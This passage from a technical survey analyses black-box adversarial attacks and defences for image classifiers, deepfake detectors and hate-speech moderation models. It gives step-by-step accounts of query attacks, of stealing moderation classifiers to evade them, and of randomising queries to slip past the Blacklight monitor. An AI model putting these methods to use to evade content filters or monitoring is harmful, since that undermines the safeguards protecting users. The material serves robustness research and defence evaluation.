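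DBMA's tables don't include the combination that looks most dangerous, a ResNet-18 stolen with DFMS-HL. With the other two surrogates, switching from Black-Box Ripper to DFMS-HL lowered accuracy by about 8 points under AutoAttack and 7 to 8 under PGD. A similar drop with a ResNet-18 would leave accuracy at about 22% under AutoAttack and 15% under PGD. This estimate extrapolates from only two cases, but the experiment would be easy to run.

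### The architecture table as a game

Game theory offers a way to choose one figure from a table like the three-by-three one. The defender picks a row, the attacker picks a column, and the entry is the resulting accuracy. The defender tries to maximize this accuracy and the attacker tries to minimize it, so this is a zero-sum game.

A cautious defender assumes that the attacker will find the best reply to any choice, and so picks the row whose worst entry is highest. This rule is called maximin. The worst entry is 26.79% for AlexNet-half, 28.44% for AlexNet and 29.48% for ResNet-18, so the defender should pick ResNet-18, which guarantees at least 29.48% against the three attackers in the table.

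The attacker can reason the same way. The defender can reach at most 50.63% accuracy against AlexNet-half, 40.56% against AlexNet and 29.48% against ResNet-18, so the attacker should also choose ResNet-18.

The two calculations give the same entry, so it is a saddle point, meaning that neither side can do better by changing its choice alone. Accuracy would fall to 28.44% if the defender switched to AlexNet and rise to 40.56% if the attacker did. The saddle point is a matched pair only because ResNet-18 is each side's strongest choice whatever the other picks, so neither side needs to know the other's choice.

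DBMA's headline figure of 50.63% is the highest entry in the table, and it would be the right one to report only if attackers could use nothing better than an AlexNet-half. A ResNet-18 is a standard network that anyone can train, and the defender in this test has one too. The defender also commits first, so once the defence is running, an attacker can train several surrogates, try a few examples from each and keep the best. An average over the columns would describe an attacker who picks a surrogate at random and never learns which works best. The figure to report is therefore the worst case over plausible attackers, along with a list of those attackers.

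Choosing the lowest of several noisy results makes the figure slightly pessimistic. If three surrogates were equally good and each result had a standard deviation of 3 points, the lowest would average about 2.5 points below their true accuracy. The entries in DBMA's ResNet-18 row are 10 and 11 points apart, so chance can explain only a small part of the difference.

The value at a saddle point also depends on which choices the game includes. If the attacker can choose PGD instead of AutoAttack, the value falls from 29.48% to 21.93%, again with a ResNet-18 on both sides. Adding a fourth surrogate or another stealing method could lower it further.

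The gain at the saddle point is unknown, because the supplement reports no attack on the undefended AlexNet with a ResNet-18 surrogate. Its only undefended result for that surrogate is against a ResNet-34. Undefended accuracy can't be below zero, so the gain is at most 29.48 points, less than either headline gain (38.98 and 32.01). If the undefended AlexNet scored 8.55%, as it did when the attacker used an AlexNet, the gain would be about 21 points.

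### When neither side has a best choice

Some games have no saddle point. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, studied a game in which the defender chooses a target network and the attacker chooses a surrogate, each either ordinary or robust. They ran nine transfer attacks on 181 networks and averaged each entry over many targets, so their entries depend less on chance than DBMA's, which come from single runs.

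The table shows the targets' accuracy on ImageNet at 4/255 under VNI-FGSM, an iterated relative of FGSM.

| Target | Ordinary surrogate | Robust surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 41.84% | 65.16% |
| Robust | 69.99% | 63.59% |

In this game, matching strategies help the attacker. The attacker wants an ordinary surrogate against an ordinary target and a robust surrogate against a robust target, while the defender wants the two to differ. Whichever pair they start from, one side has a reason to switch, so there is no saddle point.

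The solution is for both sides to choose at random with the right probabilities, which game theorists call a mixed strategy. Suppose the defender uses an ordinary network with probability q. Accuracy is then

- 41.84q + 69.99(1 − q) if the surrogate is ordinary;
- 65.16q + 63.59(1 − q) if the surrogate is robust.

The two are equal, at 63.93%, when q is about 21.5%. The attacker then gains nothing by choosing one surrogate over the other. A defender who always used a robust network would get 63.59% if the attacker knew it.

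Fenaux and colleagues conclude that openness about a defence can harm security. They found some loss from openness in 11 of 18 combinations of attack and dataset, but the loss is only 0.34 points in this example and 1.04 at most. On CIFAR-10, the same attack gives a saddle point where both sides are robust, and secrecy has no benefit. A company would gain very little from hiding whether its classifier is defended, and it would have to run an undefended classifier part of the time to gain even that.

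The results on the attacker's side are more important. Against robust CIFAR-10 targets, the best attack with ordinary surrogates lowered accuracy by 4.61 points, while the best with robust surrogates lowered it by 17.19 points, 3.73 times as much. Papers that test only ordinary surrogates therefore report results for the kind of surrogate a sensible attacker would avoid.

The surrogate's robustness seemed to matter less. Fenaux and colleagues used each of ten robust CIFAR-10 networks, ranging from the least to the most resistant, as a surrogate. For every attack, the correlation between the surrogate's robustness and the attack's success was between −0.5 and 0.5. They infer that robustness isn't a significant factor, but with only ten surrogates, a correlation of 0.5 could easily reflect either chance or a real effect.

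DBMA's attacker never trains a surrogate on adversarial examples, so the existing tables can't show whether a robust copy would do better.

Randomising can help the defender more when the available defences have different weaknesses. In *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning*, Rathbun, Mahmood and colleagues (2022) built a similar table for attackers who know the weights of every defence. Adversarial examples tailored to one defence fooled the others only 21.62% of the time on average, so a defender who switches between them at random is hard to attack with any single method. Rathbun and colleagues also designed attacks that target several defences at once, which removes some of that advantage. By contrast, a defender gains little by switching among Wang and colleagues' purifiers, because examples made through one purifier fool most of the others.

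### A defence trained against a list of surrogates

DBMA's defender trains against one surrogate. *PubDef* (Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues, 2023) instead starts from a game between attacker and defender, and trains the target against a list of surrogates that an attacker might use. The attacker downloads a public model, crafts adversarial examples on it and sends them to the target, but cannot train a network or improve the examples by querying the target repeatedly. These restrictions are meant to describe low-effort attacks that other precautions, such as query limits, don't stop.

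They first set up a small game on CIFAR-10 with four public models as surrogates and PGD as the attack. The defender has four networks, each trained on examples from one of the surrogates. Matching helps the defender in this game, since each network does well against the surrogate it was trained on. The counter-argument was that DBMA would show this same effect. The effect probably appears here because attacker and defender use the same public model with the same weights, whereas DBMA's attacker steals a new copy.

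When both sides randomise optimally, the defender in the small game averages 73.0%. A single network trained on examples from all four surrogates scores between 90.4% and 96.3% against each of them, so adding this option helped the defender far more than randomising among the old ones.

That single network is PubDef. Its training works as follows:

1. Sort the public models by how their developers trained them: normally, against small changes to every pixel (the kind of budget used so far), against changes limited in total size, or against corruptions such as noise and blur.
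2. Pick one model from each group.
3. Craft PGD examples on the chosen models in advance.
4. Train the target on clean pictures and on these examples, drawing one of the surrogates at random at each step.

For CIFAR-100 and ImageNet there are only three groups, because public models trained against changes of limited total size are hard to find.

Sitawarin and colleagues tested PubDef against 264 attacks, pairing each of 24 public models with each of 11 attack methods, and reported accuracy under the most damaging attack. Their reason is that an attacker can find a good surrogate with few queries. The attacker uses one combination of model and method for the whole test set, so this accuracy can be higher than under Goodfellow's worst case, which is chosen separately for each image.

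| Dataset | Measure | Undefended | Adversarially trained | PubDef |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | clean | 96.3% | 85.3% | 96.1% |
| | worst of 264 attacks | 0.0% | 68.8% | 88.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | clean | 81.5% | 68.8% | 76.2% |
| | worst of 264 attacks | 0.0% | 32.8% | 50.8% |
| ImageNet | clean | 80.4% | 63.0% | 78.6% |
| | worst of 264 attacks | 0.0% | 36.2% | 63.0% |

On CIFAR-10, PubDef gains almost 20 points over the best adversarially trained network of the same design and loses only 0.2 points of clean accuracy. These results are much better than DBMA's, but PubDef assumes a defender who has the training data and can retrain the classifier, and an attacker who can't steal it.

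PubDef also stays accurate against most attacks it did not train on. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy is 90.3% under the worst attack from training and 88.6% under the worst of all 264 attacks. Accuracy does not drop when only the surrogate or only the attack method changes, and it drops 1.7 points when both change. The drop on ImageNet is larger, at 7.6 points. Examples made on four models at once were no more effective than those from the best single model.

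The defender had some knowledge of the "unseen" attacks, however. When choosing which models to train against, Sitawarin and colleagues checked transfer attacks from all the public models and could swap in one that produced stronger attacks. They made one swap each for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet and none for CIFAR-10, so the CIFAR-10 result is the best evidence about unseen attacks.

The good results depend on having the right groups in the list. The researchers retrained the CIFAR-10 network with one group missing and repeated all the attacks:

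| Group left out of training | Worst-case accuracy | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| none | 88.6% | – |
| normally trained | 83.4% | −5.2 |
| trained against small changes to every pixel | 80.6% | −8.0 |
| trained against changes of limited total size | 60.1% | −28.5 |
| trained against corruptions | 56.9% | −31.7 |

In each case the most damaging attack came from the missing group. With either of the last two groups left out, PubDef does worse than ordinary adversarial training (68.8%). When the researchers picked all four training models at random, accuracy averaged 62.9%, also below adversarial training. A test that used only surrogates from the groups used in training would have missed these failures.

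PubDef protects very little against attacks other than the transfer attacks it was designed to resist. White-box PGD with enough steps reduces its accuracy to 0%, even though it scores 88.6% under the worst of 264 transfer attacks. Square Attack with 1,000 queries per image reduces its CIFAR-10 accuracy to 8.8%, compared with 67.3% for the adversarially trained network. Adding random noise to each input, a separate defence against query attacks, raises PubDef's accuracy under Square Attack to 79.8% but lowers its clean accuracy to 88.9%.

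Sitawarin and colleagues warn that a determined attacker could train a private surrogate, for instance by using the target to label pictures, and perhaps bypass PubDef. DBMA was built to defend against this kind of attacker. An attacker could easily try both stolen copies and public models, but PubDef's 264 attacks include no stolen copy of the target, and DBMA's tests don't cover public models trained on real photographs.

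## Which attacks does a surrogate test leave out?

A surrogate test sends each finished picture to the target once and counts the errors, so it does not cover an attacker who reads the target's answer, adjusts the picture and tries again. PubDef's collapse under Square Attack showed that this omission can matter a lot. DBMA's published tests include no query attack on the defended system and no adaptive attack.

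### Improving each picture on the target itself

Square Attack needs the target's scores but no gradients. It watches the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score. The picture fools the target once the margin is negative. The attack works as follows:

1. Cover the picture with random vertical stripes that raise or lower each colour value by the full budget ε.
2. Pick a square at a random position and set each colour inside it to the original value plus or minus ε, choosing the sign at random.
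3. Query the target with the result.
4. Keep the square if the margin fell, and otherwise discard it.
5. Repeat with gradually smaller squares until the margin is negative or the queries run out.

Suppose the target gives "cat" 0.60 and "dog" 0.30, a margin of 0.30. A new square changes the scores to 0.52 and 0.35, which lowers the margin to 0.17, so the attacker keeps the square. If the next square raises the margin to 0.19, the attacker discards it. In the settings that Djilani and colleagues used, the first square covers 80% of the picture, or about 200 × 200 pixels out of 224 × 224. When Suya and colleagues attacked an undefended network, the random starting pattern alone fooled it about 35% of the time, so those pictures needed no search.

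If the target returns only a label, there is usually no margin to watch. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) introduced a way round this, which is to start from a large change that already fools the target and then make it smaller. SignFlip, a later attack, applies the idea to a cap on each colour value:

1. Find any picture that the target mislabels, however different from the original, and move it towards the original by binary search, keeping the label wrong.
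2. Lower the cap on the changes slightly and query the target. Keep the smaller change if the label is still wrong.
3. Reverse the direction of a few randomly chosen changes and query again. Keep the reversal if the label is still wrong.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every change is within ε or the queries run out.

Step 3 may move the picture to a place where step 2 works again, though it doesn't make the change smaller itself. Djilani's version initially lowers the cap by 0.004 at a time, about one step on the 0–255 scale. At that rate, reducing the change from 40/255 to 4/255 takes at least 35 successful reductions, plus the failed ones.

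An attacker who sees only labels needs many queries. Suya and colleagues compared attacks that aim for one particular wrong class. With 10,000 queries per image, the best label-only attack succeeded about 20% of the time, while attacks using all the scores almost always succeeded. They also adapted Square Attack to an interface that returns only the top score. The adapted version beat the one earlier attack designed for that setting but mostly lost to SignFlip, which ignores the score. A tester whose target returns partial scores should therefore run label-only attacks too, since an attack that uses more information isn't always stronger.

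Adding a query attack to DBMA's tests would take relatively few queries. Square Attack on 1,000 images, with a limit of 1,000 queries each, needs at most a million, an eighth of what DFMS-HL needs to steal one surrogate. The attack is also worth trying because DBMA's wavelet filter always keeps local averages. A flat square shifts the average of every block inside it, so much of the change should pass through the filter, though the repair network might still undo it.

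### Using a surrogate as a head start

An attacker with a surrogate can both transfer examples and query the target. Suya and colleagues tested a simple combination in which they crafted examples on an ensemble of four surrogates, sent them to the target, and ran Square Attack only on the images where the transfer failed. They compared it with ODS-RGF, a method from Tashiro, Song and Ermon's *Diversity Can Be Transferred* (2020). ODS-RGF also uses surrogates, but to choose the directions in which it estimates the target's gradient.

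| Attack | Use of surrogates | Success rate | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | none | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | to choose directions | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Transfer first, then Square Attack | to make the first attempt | 100% | 117 |

Probably few pictures needed close to the mean of 117 queries. If a transferred example takes one query and the remaining pictures need 2,317 on average, a mean of 117 implies that about 5% of the pictures needed the longer search, or fewer if those pictures were harder than average. So the attack presumably needed a single query for at least 95% of the pictures and a long search for most of the rest.

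The reduction in queries thus depends on how often the surrogates' adversarial examples transfer. Against a target where only 3% of transferred examples succeed, the same calculation gives a mean of about 2,250 queries, barely fewer than Square Attack needs alone. A low transfer rate protects a target against this combination only by forcing the attacker to use more queries.

Other hybrids, such as BASES, use the surrogates throughout the search. TREMBA uses them to train a generator that turns a short list of numbers into a change to the picture, then searches over the list, which is much smaller than the picture. In Djilani's tests, BASES and TREMBA had success rates of 81.08% and 89.56% against an undefended ResNet-50 at a budget of 4/255. Against an adversarially trained ResNet-50, the rates fell to 2.83% and 3.56%. With four times the computation, they were 2.56% and 5.24%, so too little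 computation doesn't seem to explain the failure.

### Attacks designed for the defence

Some defences look strong only because of gradient masking, the problem that undermined Papernot's one-step attack. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on masked gradients. The researchers' new attacks broke six of the seven completely, lowering accuracy to 9% or less, and the seventh partly.

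Their attacks rest on a few general principles, and two of them matter for defences that clean the input:

- **Approximate the gradient through the filter.** Suppose a filter rounds colour values to the nearest ten. Both 103 and 104 become 100, so the slope is zero and PGD has no direction. But 106 becomes 110. The attacker sends the picture through the real filter and, when computing the gradient, pretends that the filter leaves the picture unchanged or replaces it with a smooth approximation.
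- **Average over the randomness.** If the defence adds random distortions, one gradient may reflect mostly noise. The attacker computes the gradient for many random draws and follows the average. With 20 draws, the noise in the average is about 4.5 times smaller than in a single gradient.

Both methods require gradients, so a black-box attacker would apply them to a surrogate that includes an imitation of the defence. For DBMA, the attacker could steal a copy of the classifier, put a wavelet filter and their own repair network in front of it, and run PGD through all three.

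An attacker who only sends queries also benefits from knowing about the preprocessing. If a service shrinks pictures by keeping every fourth pixel in each direction, fifteen out of every sixteen pixels have no effect, and queries that change only those pixels are wasted. An attacker who knows this can search over the small picture and copy the result into the pixels that count. *Preprocessors Matter* (Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini, 2023) studied such systems. According to a summary by Djilani and colleagues, preprocessing made attacks that didn't account for it up to seven times less effective, but attacks that did easily overcame the protection. DBMA's filter discards most of the fine detail in a picture, so testing it with an off-the-shelf query attack could overstate its robustness too.

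Later work suggests that testing a defence with some adaptive attack isn't enough. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues circumvented thirteen defences, many of which had already faced adaptive attacks in their original papers. The problem extends beyond image classification to language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues bypassed twelve language-model defences, most of them more than 90% of the time, although the original evaluations of most had found attack success rates near zero.

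These studies chose defences that the researchers thought they could learn from, so they don't show that every defence fails. Adaptive attacks also vary in how much they lower accuracy, and the one on RobustBench's MeanSparse model lowered it by only 2.18 points. But that model builds on adversarial training. Purifiers without it have a much worse record, and DBMA leaves its classifier unchanged.

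A surrogate test can help detect gradient masking, as it did in Papernot's experiment, where the transfer attack beat the white-box attack. The white-box attack normally does better, and that result doesn't rule out masking.

### Several kinds of attack on the same networks

Djilani and colleagues ran transfer, query and hybrid attacks on the same adversarially trained networks, so comparing the success rates gives an estimate of how much a transfer test misses. The table gives these rates for 5,000 ImageNet photographs with perturbations of up to 4/255. All the surrogates were trained in the ordinary way.

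| Attack | What the attacker uses | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | WideResNet-50-2 | Swin-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | the target's weights | 50.53% | 43.84% | 42.87% | 25.98% |
| Square Attack | scores | 20.58% | 16.05% | 15.09% | 8.65% |
| SignFlip | labels | 4.60% | 4.29% | 3.79% | 1.65% |
| TREMBA | surrogates and scores | 4.06% | 3.56% | 3.22% | 1.25% |
| BASES | surrogates and scores | 2.36% | 2.83% | 2.35% | 1.26% |
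| Best of ten transfer attacks | surrogates | 2.27% | 2.92% | 2.78% | 1.14% |

The ten transfer attacks succeeded on between 1.02% and 2.92% of the photographs with the ResNet-50. AutoAttack succeeded on 15 times as many photographs as the best transfer attack. Square Attack, which had no access to the weights, succeeded on more than a third as many as AutoAttack, and it might have succeeded on more with a limit above 1,000 queries per photograph.

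Whether a surrogate attack or a query attack is stronger can depend on the network. Against Swin-L, BASES with robust surrogates succeeded on 12.55% of the photographs, while Square Attack, a query attack, succeeded on 8.65%. Against the ResNet-18, the best attack with robust surrogates succeeded on 14.4% and Square Attack on 20.58%. A tester therefore needs both kinds, and even then AutoAttack finds at least twice as many errors on these two networks.

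Djilani and colleagues also contrast Square Attack's 16.06% success rate against the adversarially trained ResNet-50 with 79.04% against the undefended one. The budget for the second figure is unclear, because their summary pairs it with the result at 4/255, but the main text mentions 79% in connection with a budget of 16/255 and twice as many queries. If the larger budget is correct, the comparison exaggerates the effect of adversarial training. The figures in the table don't depend on which budget is correct.

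#### When the ranking changes

Networks that do well under AutoAttack mostly do well under black-box attacks too, but an ensemble of a robust network and an ordinary one was an exception. It ranked second on the leaderboard, and AutoAttack succeeded against it only 25.48% of the time. Yet six transfer attacks and BASES fooled it more often than they fooled any of the three robust ResNets, which ranked 17th, 18th and 21st. BASES, for example, succeeded on 4.77% of the photographs against the ensemble and 2.83% against the ResNet-50.

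The ensemble's ordinary half is again the likely reason. Most of the differences are small. For MI-FGSM, the ensemble's 2.03% and the ResNet-50's 1.68% differ by about 18 photographs out of 5,000. But the gap for BASES is too large to be sampling error, and the differences are in the same direction for all seven attacks, although the attacks share surrogates and so aren't independent. For a company worried about transfer attacks, the second-best model under AutoAttack may be a worse choice than the third-best, against which BASES succeeded only 1.16% of the time.

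#### Stopping too early

Transfer attacks can also look weak because the tester stops them too early. Suya and colleagues found that an attack often fools all the surrogates almost immediately, while its success rate on the target keeps rising for many more steps. In a test where the attack had to produce one particular wrong class, running it for longer raised its success rate from under 20% to nearly 80%. A tester who stopped as soon as the surrogates were fooled would have missed most of these successes.

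Extra steps seem to help less against robust targets. In Djilani's tests at 16/255, running five times as many steps raised the transfer attacks' success rates against the adversarially trained ResNet-50 by about 3 points at most. In one of Suya's tests with an adversarially trained network, success peaked at around ten steps and then declined. Since the surrogate's loss doesn't show when to stop, a tester should measure success against the target at several step counts.

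### Do query limits, noise and monitoring help?

Defenders can reply that a real service wouldn't let an attacker send thousands of variations of one picture. *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (2025) makes this argument for malware scanners. In its tests, Square Attack averaged 2,847 queries and succeeded 24.3% of the time, and the paper argues that attacks with results like these are expensive and easy to detect.

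The argument is reasonable for that defence but doesn't hold for every target. If an attack needs a mean of 117 queries per picture, a limit of 10,000 queries a day would still let an attacker alter about 85 pictures a day from one account. A limit helps most when the target is hard to fool, since the attacker needs many queries for each picture.

#### Noise

Adding noise makes it harder to tell whether a small change helped. Suppose a new square lowers the margin by 0.01, but the defence adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each margin. A single comparison is barely better than chance. The attacker can repeat each query and compare averages, but needs about 200 queries for each version just to reduce the standard error of the difference to 0.01. Noise can therefore force a query attack to use many more queries, even though the adversarial examples remain.

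Adding noise restored most of PubDef's accuracy under Square Attack but lowered its clean accuracy somewhat. As far as the reported set-up shows, the test did not include an attack that averages repeated queries, so it probably overstates the protection against an attacker who expects the noise.

Some defences avoid the loss of clean accuracy by altering only the scores. Djilani and colleagues describe one from 2022, Adversarial Attack on Attackers, which changes the scores to lead an attack in the wrong direction. An attacker who uses only labels can ignore such changes if the top label stays the same. An attacker who knows about the defence can also try to correct for it, and *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) targets these adaptive, score-based attacks.

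#### Monitoring

A monitor checks each new query for near-duplicates among earlier ones. An early version compared queries only within each account, so an attacker can evade it by using several accounts, as *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) notes. Blacklight, a later monitor, slides a window across each picture and computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of the contents at each position. Nearly identical pictures share many fingerprints, so Blacklight flags a query when the number of matches exceeds a threshold.

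*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) tested the Blacklight monitor against several label-only attacks. Blacklight detected one of the competing attacks 95% of the time and the others every time. The paper then adds randomness to its own attack's queries so that they no longer produce matching fingerprints, and reports that this version evades Blacklight. The high detection rates therefore apply to attackers who don't know about Blacklight or don't try to avoid it. Tests of other defences have the same weakness when they leave out adaptive attacks.

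Lowering the threshold would catch more attacks but also wrongly flag more customers. For example, successive frames from a security camera are nearly identical, and *Enhancing Stateful Detection* warns that both kinds of monitor may flag them as malicious.

Even a perfect monitor of this kind would miss an attacker who builds a surrogate by querying the service with varied pictures and then sends each finished adversarial example once. If a service can enforce strict limits on repeated queries, a surrogate test becomes more relevant, because transfer attacks are the ones that remain. But the robustness claim then depends on both the monitor and the classifier, so a tester should attack both.

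### An attack with a guarantee

All the attacks so far can fail without showing whether an adversarial example exists. Chistyakova and Pautov (2026), in *Contract And Conquer*, propose a black-box attack that must succeed within a fixed number of rounds if certain assumptions hold. It builds a new surrogate for each picture:

1. Query the target with the picture and 299 others that resemble it, and train a small surrogate on the answers.
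2. Use the surrogate to craft an adversarial example within a distance δ of the picture.
3. Send the example to the target, and stop if the target gives the same wrong label as the surrogate.
4. Otherwise, add the example and the target's answer to the training data.
5. Restrict the next search to a smaller region around the failed example, and return to training.

The proof relies on the examples getting closer together. In each round, the largest distance allowed between one example and the next is multiplied by a factor t, slightly below 1. The surrogate must also reproduce all the target's stored answers with some confidence, meaning that half the gap between its top two class scores always exceeds a margin m. Finally, its scores can't change faster than a rate γ as the picture changes.

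After enough rounds, two successive examples are so close that the surrogate has to give them the same label. The newer one fools the surrogate, so the surrogate also gives the older one that wrong label. But the older example is in the training data, where surrogate and target agree. The target must therefore have mislabelled it too. This happens at the latest in round n, where

tⁿ⁻¹ · δ < m / γ

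In the experiments, t was 0.99 and δ was 0.125. If, for illustration, m were 0.1 and γ were 10, the guarantee would take effect after about 252 further rounds. Most tests allowed 500 queries per picture, and the first step uses 300, leaving 200, so the attack could run out of queries before the guarantee applied. A steeper surrogate would need more rounds.

The more serious limitation is that the theorem assumes the attacker can fool the surrogate in every round. If the target has no adversarial example within δ, the theorem's conclusion is false, so at least one of its assumptions must fail. For instance, the surrogate may learn from the target's correct answers until the attacker can no longer fool it in the remaining region. We therefore can't use the guarantee to show in advance that a particular target is vulnerable. Chistyakova and Pautov list weakening this assumption as future work.

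The method found an adversarial example for every picture in tests with 100 pictures each from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Its targets were an ordinary ResNet-50 and ViT-B, and it typically needed smaller changes to individual colour values than the other methods. But the changes were still large. On the 0–255 scale, the largest change to any value in a picture averaged 31 to 42 steps on ImageNet and 13 to 18 on CIFAR-10, whereas most of the tests above use budgets of 4 and 8 steps. None of the targets were defended, so the experiments don't show whether the attack would work on a system such as DBMA.

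Chistyakova and Pautov suggest that regulators could use such a method to prove that a system is not robust. Any adversarial example within the agreed budget already proves this for that image, whichever attack found it. A guarantee would add more if a failed search were also evidence of robustness, but here the search may have failed only because the surrogate didn't meet the assumptions.

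## Do the findings hold for classifiers outside small image benchmarks?

Almost all the evidence so far comes from CIFAR-10, ImageNet and similar collections. Three studies from 2026 ran surrogate attacks on detectors of deepfakes, hate speech and malicious network traffic, which people have reason to evade. None of them tested a defence like DBMA, but their results are relevant to choosing a surrogate and interpreting a low transfer rate.

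### Sixty deepfake detectors

In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) trained 60 deepfake detectors, which label pictures of faces as real or manipulated. They trained one for each combination of six network designs, two kinds of pretraining and five training sets. Pretraining, a first round of training on another task, used either ImageNet's everyday categories or face recognition. Four of the training sets each contained one type of manipulation, such as face swapping, and the fifth contained all four.

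The researchers used each of the 60 detectors as a surrogate to alter 2,000 manipulated pictures, at a budget of 8/255, and tested the altered pictures on the other 59. This gave 3,540 surrogate-target pairs for each attack. An attack succeeded if the target classified a picture as manipulated before the alteration and as real afterwards.

They used two attacks, AutoAttack and CW-EOT. They ran AutoAttack without the DLR loss, which requires a third logit that a two-class detector doesn't have. CW-EOT is a version of C&W that averages its loss over slightly rotated, shifted, resized and noisy copies of the picture. Both attacks fooled the surrogate itself more than 99% of the time on average.

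To find out what makes a surrogate effective, Mamede and colleagues compared pairs that share a property against pairs that don't, holding the other properties fixed. The table gives the difference in success rate, in percentage points.

| Surrogate and target share | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| the exact network design | +22.34 | +13.48 |
| pretraining | +9.39 | +21.25 |
| training data | +3.19 | +19.03 |
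| only the broad family (convolutional or transformer) | +3.73 | +7.12 |

All eight differences remain statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Sharing a design matters most under AutoAttack, while pretraining and training data matter most under CW-EOT, so the best surrogate for one attack may not be the best for another. The effect of pretraining is relevant in practice because many developers start from the same few public networks, which an attacker can also download.

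#### What the averages hide

Averaged over all surrogates, AutoAttack succeeded 7.21% of the time and CW-EOT 19.52%. A tester who picked one surrogate at random would probably have concluded that these detectors resist transfer attacks fairly well. Mamede and colleagues therefore also counted an attack on a picture as successful if an example from any surrogate fooled the target.

| Success rate | AutoAttack | CW-EOT | Either attack |
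|---|---|---|---|
| average over surrogates | 7.21% | 19.52% | – |
| any of the 59 surrogates | 91.90% | 90.01% | 96.37% |
| any surrogate with a different design and without the target's full training data | 29.71% | 62.59% | 64.48% |

The last row is the most informative because it excludes attackers who can closely imitate the target. Even without them, nearly two thirds of the images had at least one version that got past the classifier.

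The surrogate that succeeds can differ from picture to picture, so these high figures don't mean that each target has one surrogate that defeats it. If each of 59 surrogates fooled a target on a random 7.21% of pictures, at least one would succeed on 98.8% of them, even though each surrogate would usually fail. To reach 96.37%, an attacker would have to try up to 118 versions of a picture on the target, or know in advance which one works. The pairs with the same design better indicate what one well-chosen surrogate can do. They averaged 21% to 32% under AutoAttack, depending on the design, or roughly three to four times the overall average.

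The detectors also performed unevenly. A detector is commonly scored by how often it rates a random fake above a random real picture, and guessing achieves 50%. The detectors trained on one type of manipulation averaged 93.1% on that type, but all 60 averaged only 75.3% on the full mixture and 62.6% on a second collection. The attacked pictures covered all four types, and a fake is presumably easier to hide from a detector that barely recognises it. Each detector also comes from a single training run, and none has a defence against attacks.

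### Small changes to text and tables

Attacks on images can be limited by how much each pixel value changes, for example by at most 8/255 of its range, but words have no such numerical scale. Attacks on text swap words, introduce typos or rephrase sentences, and researchers limit them by the share of words changed or by a similarity score. Neither limit guarantees that the correct label stays the same. Deleting "not" from "the film was not good" changes only one word in five but reverses the meaning, so someone has to read the altered texts to check their labels.

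Columns in a table have different units, so the tester usually rescales them all to run from 0 to 1 before applying a budget. The altered row must also describe something that could exist. Suppose a connection sends 1,000 bytes in 10 packets, at an average of 100 bytes each. If an attack raises the total to 1,500 bytes without changing the packet count or the average, no real traffic could match the record.

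These differences also prevent testers from running AutoAttack unchanged. Its gradient attacks add small amounts to each input value, but adding a small amount to a word's numerical representation usually doesn't produce another word. Many classifiers for tables consist of decision trees, which compare one feature at a time with a threshold. Their output stays constant until a feature crosses a threshold, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Square Attack needs no gradients, but it relies on squares of neighbouring pixels, which have no equivalent in sentences or tables.

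### Hate-speech detectors

In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) repeated and extended a 2025 study of hate-speech detectors. Their surrogate attacks targeted Google's Perspective, OpenAI's omni-moderation and an open model called TweetHate. They stole each one by training two standard language models, RoBERTa and BERT, on its answers. The copies agreed with their targets on 92% to 95% of texts held back from training.

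The table compares the success rates of one word-level attack run directly on the target (a query attack) and on a stolen copy (a transfer attack). Each rate is an average over three sets of 120 texts.

| Target | Direct attack | Through RoBERTa copy | Through BERT copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 92.2% | 38.7% | 37.1% |
| omni-moderation | 95.8% | 32.4% | 26.3% |
| TweetHate | 98.0% | 51.8% | 19.9% |

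Attacks built on stolen copies succeeded 19% to 60% of the time, with 15 of the 18 results between 21% and 52%. All the direct attacks in the study, including weaker ones, succeeded 66% to 99% of the time. Attacks on the copies themselves succeeded 90% to 100% of the time, so most of the loss occurs when the attacks are transferred to the target classifier.

The TweetHate results support the earlier point that fidelity is a poor predictor of transfer. The two copies of TweetHate agreed with it on 94.3% and 92.2% of the original study's texts, yet the RoBERTa copy was more than twice as effective for attacks. This may be because TweetHate's design is closer to RoBERTa's. Letting the attacker use the copy's gradients barely helped. Becker and colleagues describe a slight improvement, but it averages 1.4 points across the 18 combinations, and the success rate rose in only nine of them.

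A direct attack on Perspective needed about 350 queries per text, which takes nearly six minutes at the free limit of 60 requests a minute. Querying Perspective with all 7,282 texts available for training a copy would take about two hours at the same limit, and each text crafted on the copy then needs one query. A low transfer rate can therefore still matter for a detector that faces large numbers of texts.

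The figures are imprecise, since sampling error alone is up to 9 percentage points either way with 120 texts. The original study also selected its texts with a lower threshold for "hate" than it used to score the attacks, so OpenAI's older detector already let through 6 of the 120 before they were altered. On a fresh sample, Becker and colleagues found that direct attacks succeeded about 6 percentage points less often on average.

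They also read ten altered texts for each direct attack and target. For most attacks, 70% to 100% of the texts were still equally hateful. Paraphrasing had a reported success rate of 84.9% against Perspective, but only three of the ten paraphrases were still equally hateful. If that share is typical, only about 25% of the paraphrases both evaded the detector and remained equally hateful. Ten examples allow only a rough estimate, and the results for stolen copies include no such check.

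### Network traffic

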